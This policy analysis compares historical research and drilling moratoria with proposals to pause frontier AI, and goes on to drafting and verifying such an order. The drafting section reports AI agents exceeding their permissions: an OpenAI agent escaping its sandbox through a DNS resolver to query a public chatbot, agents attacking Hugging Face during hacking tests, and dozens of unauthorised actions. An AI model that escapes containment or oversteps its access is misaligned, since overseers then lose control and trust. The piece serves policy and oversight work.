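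Nobody had the legal authority to order this halt, since the Academy can only advise. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American medical research, could have withheld grants, but the committee asked it to issue safety guidelines, not to enforce the halt.

Nobody inspected laboratories either. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a federal ethics commission, found no known violation of the voluntary halt. The experiments fitted on a laboratory bench, so violations could have gone unnoticed. But the field was small, and a scientist who broke the halt could hardly have published the result without admitting it.

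The halt ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. The precautions had four levels, ranging from little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, showers on leaving and filtered exhaust air. Researchers doing riskier work would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

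An NIH committee adopted the conference's draft as interim rules on the day the meeting ended, but the final guidelines took another 16 months. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He issued the guidelines that June without waiting for a legally required study of their environmental effects, which could have taken years.

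#### The leverage of research funding

The guidelines were not law, but NIH made compliance a condition of its funding, and it supported the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes. A university scientist who ignored the rules could lose the money needed to run a laboratory. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded.

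The threat of losing a grant did not apply to companies that paid for their own research. Government lawyers thought an executive order could not bind private laboratories without a statute authorizing it, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that covering all research would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), most companies nevertheless followed the guidelines voluntarily. They probably gave up little by doing so, because the industry was young and a scandal might have revived the bills.

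The first known breach came once the work had obvious commercial value. Early in 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone mammalian genes. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently misunderstood the rule at first. He later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with certified material. The laboratory's leaders announced the success in May without mentioning the breach. NIH's deputy director had discussed the problem with one of them in March, but the public learned of it only in September, from a reporter at *Science*. A government that relies on researchers to report their own breaches may learn of one without telling anyone else, even though competitors need to know whether the others have stopped.

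The halt gave scientists and officials time to write rules, which NIH relaxed as evidence accumulated. In 1981 it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a review of the first 20 years by two of Asilomar's organisers, reported millions of experiments and no documented harm to public health. The halt therefore never faced the danger it was designed to prevent. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, concluded that the precautions would have helped somewhat against a truly dangerous organism, but perhaps not enough. The bacteria weakened as a precaution turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

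#### Whether Asilomar deserves its reputation

Critics say that scientists, who often cite Asilomar as proof that they can regulate themselves, remember it too kindly. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the organisers reduced the question to the accidental escape of organisms, the risk they understood best. They kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified crops, which later led to boycotts, import restrictions and a trade dispute. Most participants were American, and none came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private". A 2025 essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society adds that governing science this way may win public acquiescence for a while but has since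 bred distrust.

Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out deliberately, because the meeting was short and the applications were still speculative. Twenty-five years later, a nonscientist participant brought many of the original leaders back, along with historians and ethicists. The group agreed that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had narrowed the questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also defends the record, citing the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

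The narrow agenda probably made a quick agreement possible, but it left the public out, and the government had to make up for that. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, to the dismay of the committee chairman, who had just finished drafting them. At the end of 1978 the government added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology. AI companies could likewise settle a narrow technical question among themselves, such as which hacking ability should stop a training run, but they would have no more right than the biologists did to decide in private what risks the public should bear.

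### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Virologists use it to learn how a virus might evolve into a pandemic strain, but the altered virus could itself start a pandemic if it escaped. In 2012, after two groups reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, influenza researchers paused such work for about a year. In 2014, a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, renewed concern. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, one of several scientists who had urged limits on the most dangerous experiments, called the government's response "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

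The White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded on 17 October 2014 by announcing a pause in funding. They needed no new authority, since the government can decide what research it pays for. The pause covered research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes or the monitoring of natural viruses.

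The terms were looser for work already under way. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), officials stopped research under government contracts but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause. NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the lead scientists, asking them to judge whether it applied to their own experiments. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

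NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that 21 projects had been halted. NIH allowed 10 of them to continue during the pause, five on influenza and five on MERS. The exceptions were defensible, because MERS was killing people at the time and researchers needed infected animals to test treatments. But NIH exempted almost half the projects, which suggests that officials had made the original pause too broad or that scientists found the exception easy to use.

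Officials could monitor compliance through the usual funding paperwork, since they knew which projects they funded, where the work was done and who led it. They had no comparable information about privately or foreign-funded research, which the pause did not restrict.

HHS said the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. It planned on 12 months, but the pause lasted 38. A federal advisory board held hearings, commissioned a study of risks and benefits, and made recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 HHS adopted a review process and NIH lifted the pause. From then on, a funding agency had to refer any proposal likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen to a committee of HHS officials from several disciplines. The committee asked whether the likely benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory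 could do the work securely. The agency then made the final decision on funding.

The pause thus led to a permanent review process for the riskiest work, but the committee reviewed only three projects in its first several years, partly because it saw only the projects that funding agencies referred to it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that HHS had not defined when researchers should "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous result. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if a pause covered training runs likely to produce a dangerous ability, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

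#### The 2025 restrictions

The Biden administration wrote a broader replacement policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Within the United States, agencies had to suspend funding for such work at least until the new policy was ready. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

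In July 2025 *Nature* reported that NIH had flagged more than 40 projects for possible suspension, including some on tuberculosis, so the new pause covered much more than the three groups of viruses included in 2014. The 120-day deadline passed in early September without a replacement policy, which left researchers with no date for resuming. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for legislation. The government still had no general power to apply such rules to private laboratories, nearly 50 years after officials had told Congress that the recombinant DNA guidelines could not cover them.

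### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. President Barack Obama asked the Interior Department, which leases the seabed to oil companies, for a safety review within 30 days. On 28 May, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months.

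Salazar had a legal power made for the purpose, which let Interior suspend offshore activity that posed an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm (Schiff, 2010, *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*). The order stopped work at 33 wells and barred new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, while wells already producing oil could continue. Interior could easily check compliance because it had issued every permit and knew where each rig was, and a drilling rig at sea is hard to hide.

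#### The injunction and the second order

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies and shipyards soon joined. Together they employed more than 11,000 people. None of them was an oil producer. Similarly, a chipmaker or data-centre builder that lost business might sue over an AI pause even if every frontier developer welcomed it.

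On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). Feldman accepted that the record supported new safety rules, but not a halt this broad. The government had not explained why one company's accident made every other rig an imminent danger, although most of those rigs had passed inspections since the explosion. Its safety report generally treated deep water as starting at 1,000 feet, while the moratorium started at 500. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered alternatives, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). The government had also damaged its credibility, because the safety report implied that outside engineers had endorsed the six-month halt and several of them publicly said that they had not.

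Supporters of the moratorium thought the judge had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, argued that after a jumbo jet crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Regulators later did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. The comparison works best if the machines share a design. The rigs differed in age, equipment and operator, so the government needed evidence of a common weakness, such as unreliable blowout preventers (the valves that seal a well in an emergency).

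An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium on 8 July. Four days later Salazar issued a second one, due to end on 30 November. It defined the halted work by type of blowout preventer instead of water depth, and came with a much fuller explanation. It stopped largely the same rigs. Few had restarted in the meantime, because Salazar had promised a new order on the day Feldman ruled against him. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011) records. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012, because the injunction had not expressly forbidden a new order. The government could keep most drilling stopped despite losing in court because Salazar already had the power to suspend drilling and only had to justify its use better.

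#### The end of the moratorium and its cost

Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. By then, Interior had issued rules requiring independent experts to certify well designs and blowout preventers, and BP's well was sealed. But companies still needed permits under the new rules, and the department didn't approve the first comparable deepwater well until the end of February 2011. For some companies, the halt therefore lasted about nine months instead of the official four and a half.

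A federal study in September 2010 estimated that the moratorium would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and reduce spending in the Gulf by $1.8 billion. Interior had earlier estimated about 23,000 job losses, but many rig owners kept their crews. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, estimated $2.1 billion in lost output and about 8,000 lost jobs in the Gulf states, in a study for a group that favours oil production. The two later estimates are close despite their different funders, but both predate the slow return of permits.

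The spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. If the whole $1.8 billion counts as a loss, the moratorium was worth its cost if it reduced the chance of another such spill by at least three percentage points, but nobody knows whether it did. It gave the Interior Department time to write rules and the industry time to build equipment for capping a runaway well, but the department could have written the rules and required the equipment while letting the safest rigs drill.

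### Comparison with frontier AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Deepwater drilling | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | A small research field in several countries | 21 funded projects | 33 wells, about 20 companies | A handful of companies, some of them abroad |
| **Ease of observation** | Low | High for federally funded work, low for the rest | High | High for large data centres, low for the work inside them |
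| **Commercial stakes** | Low in 1974, rising by 1977 | Low | High | Very high |
| **Government leverage** | Research grants | Research grants and contracts | Leases, permits and a power to suspend work | No grants to withhold and no law written for a pause |

Frontier AI resembles all three cases in having few actors, which makes a pause easier to negotiate and monitor. The biologists also persuaded colleagues abroad to join them, but those colleagues belonged to the same scientific community and were not working for rival powers. The drilling order faced no foreign competition, because nobody could drill in American waters without American permission. A domestic AI pause would have no such protection from foreign competitors, and some countries did not want to join earlier international standstills, such as those on nuclear testing and whaling.

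Officials could locate the largest AI data centres about as easily as an oil rig, but they could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. In that respect AI is closer to recombinant DNA research, where outsiders could not see which experiments a laboratory was running. The biologists managed without inspectors partly because they expected to publish their results, but AI companies keep much of their most valuable research secret, and a developer can profit from a forbidden training run without announcing it.

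Drilling is the closest precedent because of the commercial stakes. The biologists in 1974 were deferring work that had no practical application yet, while an AI pause would delay companies' next products. The biologists' voluntary restraint held at first but started to weaken within two years, even though they had little money at risk. AI companies have far more to lose, and they and their suppliers are likely to challenge a compulsory pause in court within days.

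The biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases is that the government has less leverage. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so withholding grants would hardly affect them, and they need no federal lease or permit to train a model. Even if Congress authorised a pause by statute, *Hornbeck* suggests that officials would still have to justify how they used that power. After the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI's models, officials would have needed evidence to stop Google and Anthropic as well, showing either that those companies' models shared the weakness or that a race between the companies was itself the danger. Officials would do well to gather such evidence before an accident, because Salazar's department lost its case after having 30 days to prepare it.

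## Writing the order: what stops, when it starts and when it ends

The drafters of an order to pause AI development should take as much care as Salazar did with the second drilling order, and they should start before a crisis. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out in advance how to slow AI, policymakers will resort to a flawed version later.

### Whom the order covers

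An order can identify developers by the size of their models, by what they spend, or by name. Laws usually measure a model by the number of computing operations used to train it, which a company knows before a run starts. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about three days, and 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about a month. These thresholds become a poorer guide to a model's abilities each year, because better methods get more out of the same compute. They also miss a developer whose progress comes from thousands of small experiments.

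A spending test covers that developer. SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, combines both tests. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. (They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.) Both conditions depend on what a developer has already done, so a well-funded newcomer could finish its first large model before the law applied to it. A drafter could prevent this by also covering anyone who has reserved enough compute for such a run. Affiliated companies should count as one, or a developer could divide its research among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold.

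Naming the companies would be quickest, but the list would soon be out of date, and a company on it could claim the government was singling it out.

### Which work stops

The order can stop developers from training new models, using them in their own research, or releasing them. A ban on release alone would allow recursive self-improvement to continue. Anthropic's recent delay suggests that a ban on large training runs may achieve little by itself, although it sounds much stronger than a ban on release.

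#### Why a six-week delay postpones so little

Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. That training run has to wait six weeks, but Lifland estimated that the wait delays reaching dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

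While the run is delayed, Anthropic's staff and its existing models keep looking for better methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster than its predecessor did, the loss is 42 days × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is only an illustration, and Lifland's model is more elaborate, but the same reasoning applies to any order that stops training and allows research to continue.

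Such a delay is also cheap. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). That is little evidence of how investors would react to a pause that made the company give up its next product.

#### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to slow development. They would start with the simplest and move on to the more demanding ones, choosing either the second or the third.

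The simplest order is a temporary halt to all gains in capability, including in models that a company keeps for itself. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute for external inference (running models for customers). Inspectors would then only have to confirm that nothing else was running. Taken literally, the rule would also stop safety research, so it is best suited to a short emergency. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume.

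The second option sets minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. Because the research is published, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company could count capability work as safety research, but its rivals would get the code and results too.

Under the third, a company would have to wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. It also delays when models doing research become capable enough to sabotage that research.

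The fourth option is a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an existential risk below 1% per month, a limit that compounds to more than 11% over a year. A company could decide for itself how to stay below the limit, for instance by adopting a safer method that needs ten times the compute. But no test can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% one, so the limit would depend on the assessors' judgement, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. Lifland and colleagues called this option their best guess at the ideal system. The project has since argued that it is the wrong approach for now, and Lifland prefers a cap on research compute.

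#### What the 70% and 25% minimums would do

Together, the two minimums leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else. A company that used 50% for capability work would have to cut that to at most 5%.

Some companies may spend even more than that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. It would have to cut its research compute nearly thirteenfold and almost quadruple the compute serving customers, even if it had to lower its prices to find those customers. Another 7% of its compute is idle because of downtime, spare machines and new equipment that is not yet running. That is more than the 5% left over, so the order should apply the percentages only to compute in use.

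The tenfold cut would also lose its effect over time. The table shows a company that starts with 100 units of compute. In this illustration, the company's stock of chips doubles in the first year and better methods make each unit three times as productive.

| Situation | Calculation | Effective capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 50% of 100 | 50 |
| The order takes effect | 5% of 100 | 5 |
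| The chip stock doubles | 5% of 200 | 10 |
| Methods also become three times as productive | 5% of 200, times 3 | 30 |
| The company also mislabels 5% of its compute | 10% of 200, times 3 | 60 |

Without mislabelling, growth at these rates would cancel the cut in about 15 months. The order itself should slow the search for better methods, so the cut would probably last longer. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would last about 25 months.

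Mislabelling has such a large effect because the permitted share is so small. A company can mislabel work without lying, since research on making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work that also produces a better product. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Work for customers can be hard to classify too, because a company may train its next model on the answers that customers receive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version of the proposal, argues that thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 5% allowance.

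A looser limit that auditors can measure may therefore work better than a very tight one. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capability research at 15%, which is a cut of a little over fourfold for their example company. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI research on AI, by a year. They doubt this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year preparing something more durable.

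An order could also limit the amount of compute used for capability work instead of its share, so that new chips would not raise the limit. Better methods could still advance capabilities within that limit. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities regularly, partly with private tests that companies cannot prepare for, and adjust the minimums accordingly. Officials would then need the power to tighten limits as well as relax them.

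### What the companies proposed

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a power to hold back dangerous models. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process. This goes further than Amodei's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have let the government block only deployment, on the grounds of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. The November outline would also let states set stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

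The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

#### How much a waiting period slows development

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. It is still longer than a single wait because each new AI model has to wait and the lost time accumulates. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation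 of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of figures come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström scorns Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. But the experiment may do more than the six-week training delay, because it slows the use of each new model in research. If Anthropic continued it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would postpone the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

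The effect also depends on details that a company could exploit. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might advance in small steps, none of which counts as significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) closes this gap by comparing each version with the last model that completed its waiting period. The period would start when the developer gave an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. SB 27's waiting period instead starts at the last change to a model's weights, so a company that kept updating a model could never use it for research.

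The third AI Futures option sets a much longer waiting period, with a minimum age of nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as such deployment lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag works better over the long term. SB 27 combines the two, and both would apply from 1 April 2027.

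#### OpenAI's ceilings

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common ceilings on model capability that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. He did not give a level for the first ceiling or a starting date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's.

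One of Pachocki's measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number means better prediction. A ceiling on capability based on perplexity would set a minimum score. The measure is precise and hard to dispute. But later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a ceiling would also need direct tests of such abilities.

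Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman wrote that the limits could rise as people became more capable and confidence in safety measures grew. This principle would be even harder to write into an order than Pachocki's ceilings, because there is no agreed scale for comparing the intelligence of models and people.

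Amodei's waiting period slows development but does not stop it. Under OpenAI's ceilings, a company that hit the limit before reaching the safety milestone would have to stop improving its models. The ceilings amount to a conditional pause, although Altman insisted in September that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*).

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, joined Hassabis in supporting Amodei's call in September, but neither man specified limits that a drafter could copy. OpenAI has asked governments to help with monitoring and coordination, and in October it promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon" (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

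### What starts the pause

A pause can begin on a fixed date, after an incident, or when a model reaches a specified ability. OpenAI's halts in 2026 show how the last two work.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company tests unreleased models. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed the escape and said it had stopped training and testing its newest models. It had already halted training for two weeks in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and the September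 escape got past the security improvements that followed (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

An incident is a persuasive trigger because officials can point to a dated event instead of relying on a forecast. But a pause triggered this way starts only after something has gone wrong, and the government may hear of the incident only if the company detects and reports it. A company that expects every report to stop its work has a reason to look less carefully for incidents. The order also needs a scale of severity. OpenAI has admitted to dozens of unauthorised actions by its agents, and if each one triggered a pause, the industry would almost always be paused.

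A capability trigger can work earlier. In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model and slowed the rest because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached "Critical", a level in the company's own safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The confirmation did not halt Astra, which the company was by then preparing to release with stronger safeguards. A government's order should therefore state what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and whether a developer must stop as soon as it can't rule out that the model has done so.

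Another possible trigger comes from Pachocki, who said laboratories may need to slow down as AI automates more research and their monitoring becomes less reliable, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). A drafter could turn this into a test in which evaluators plant harmful behaviour and measure how much of it the laboratory's monitors catch. A falling score would start the pause even if nobody had been harmed.

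A fixed date, like the one in SB 27, avoids disputes about evidence and gives every company the same notice. But it is not tied to the danger, and companies may rush to finish their largest training runs before it.

The best trigger depends on how many companies have to stop. An escape at one company is good grounds for halting that company, but after *Hornbeck* it is weak grounds for halting its rivals. For an industry-wide pause, a capability threshold or a failure of monitoring is easier to defend, because the government can test every developer against it.

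### What may continue

OpenAI's September halt covered only internal work. ChatGPT and the company's paid service for software developers kept running. Exempting existing services protects customers and makes a pause much easier to accept, but it also lets companies keep earning money for chips and staff. The exemption should cover only models already on sale when the order takes effect, since otherwise a company could present a new model as an update to an old service.

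There is a strong case for exempting safety research, because researchers need access to powerful models to find out how they fail. SB 27 would let a developer train, evaluate and sell a new model during its waiting period, and use it for safety and security. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during tests of their hacking abilities, and the September agent was also undergoing tests. An unconditional exemption for safety testing would have let both sets of tests continue. OpenAI avoided this problem by stopping evaluation along with training. A government could limit the exemption to tests in facilities that an outside inspector had approved.

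Emergencies need a narrower exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage, a developer may have a newer one that could help stop it. Under annawang's proposal, an auditor could release one named version for that incident alone, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Developers would probably use any broader exception heavily. NIH exempted almost half of the projects halted by the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research.

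### How the pause ends

A fixed term is easy to understand and to defend in court. But if a pause ends after six months whatever happens, a company can wait it out and has little reason to spend the time on safety. It has more reason to do so if the pause ends only when it meets certain conditions. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had run further simulated attacks on the system. An outsider could check both. The company also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. A government might likewise require developers to discard a model that caused a pause instead of resuming its training.

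Conditions for ending a pause become harder to check as the danger grows. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. That may be the right goal, but honest experts could disagree for years about whether developers had met it. A drafter would have to break it down into testable results, such as a minimum share of planted sabotage that monitors must catch. Developers would then tailor their work to the test, so the evaluators should keep part of it secret.

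The order should probably combine the two, with a term of perhaps six months that the government can renew if it publishes evidence that developers have not met the conditions. The order must also specify what happens if nobody decides in time. Opponents can end a pause that lapses by default just by delaying the decision, while one that continues by default can become permanent. This almost happened with the gain-of-function pause, which lasted 38 months instead of the planned 12.

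OpenAI decided for itself when its halts would end. That is acceptable in a voluntary halt but not in a coordinated one, because each company profits from an early finish. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Outside evaluators are better placed than the companies to report whether a model passes the tests. But whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a political judgement, so an official who answers to the public should make it and publish the reasons. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested whatever the procedure, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

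### The rebound objection

Some opponents argue that a pause only stores up progress, because chip factories keep running and researchers keep thinking. The first models after a pause could then be far more capable than the last ones before it. Researchers call this an overhang. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers pacing because it lets governments adjust the speed as they go.

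Suppose a company's stock of chips doubles every year and all its large training runs stop for a year. The first run after the pause can use twice as many chips as the last one before it. The company would have had those chips by then anyway, so the pause does not make the more powerful model arrive sooner. But without the pause, the company would have built several intermediate models, and people would have discovered their faults one at a time. After the pause, the developer and the public face the whole increase at once.

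The jump in capabilities when a pause ends is smaller if fewer ideas pile up during it. A ban that covers only large training runs leaves researchers free to collect improvements for the next one, which is why annawang's waiting period lets training continue. A cap on capability research also limits experiments, so fewer improvements accumulate. Chips are harder to deal with because, although the 70% minimum keeps them serving customers, a company could switch them back to training within days of the order's expiry.

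A government can deal with that by lifting the limit in stages. If it let the permitted share of capability work double every three months, a company would take about ten months to go from 5% back to 50%. Evaluators could test the new models at each stage, and the government could keep the limit unchanged if the models failed. This closely resembles the steps Altman and Brockman want, but it requires the government's powers to last longer than the pause.

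Stored chips may also help the country that pauses. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. Chips matter more as AI takes over research, because they determine how many AI researchers a country can run. The United States might therefore lose little or no speed overall by slowing down, provided export controls keep the advantage in place. But the more chips a country saves for a quick recovery, the larger the jump when it lifts the limits, so a government relying on Parrack's argument has more reason to lift them slowly.

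## Checking that companies have stopped

To check a coordinated pause, inspectors need to know where the developers' chips are, what the chips are running, and whether the companies are using new models in their own research. A new model that a company uses only internally may leave no trace outside the company. Governments have so far mostly taken companies at their word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that American, European and British policies all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

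### Where the chips are

Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023, so a government can start counting chips there. A register would give each chip an identity number and record every sale, move and disposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that key suppliers should register their production sites with a central verifier. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips made with the number they find. If manufacturers had delivered a million chips and the declared data centres held 970,000, inspectors would have to trace the other 30,000. At the speed assumed earlier for a large cluster, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Ansari judges that a register needs engineering work but no new research. The register would be least reliable for chips sold before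 it opened.

Response times can also help to prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could run on some chips already in use, such as Nvidia's H100, but nobody has yet deployed it for this purpose on a large scale.

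Electricity use can reveal undeclared data centres. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, uses 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Utilities already meter this, and the waste heat shows up in infrared images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and aerial images with news reports, social media posts and visits to suspicious sites. But power data cannot show whether a data centre is training AI or, say, running climate models, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection raises false alarms.

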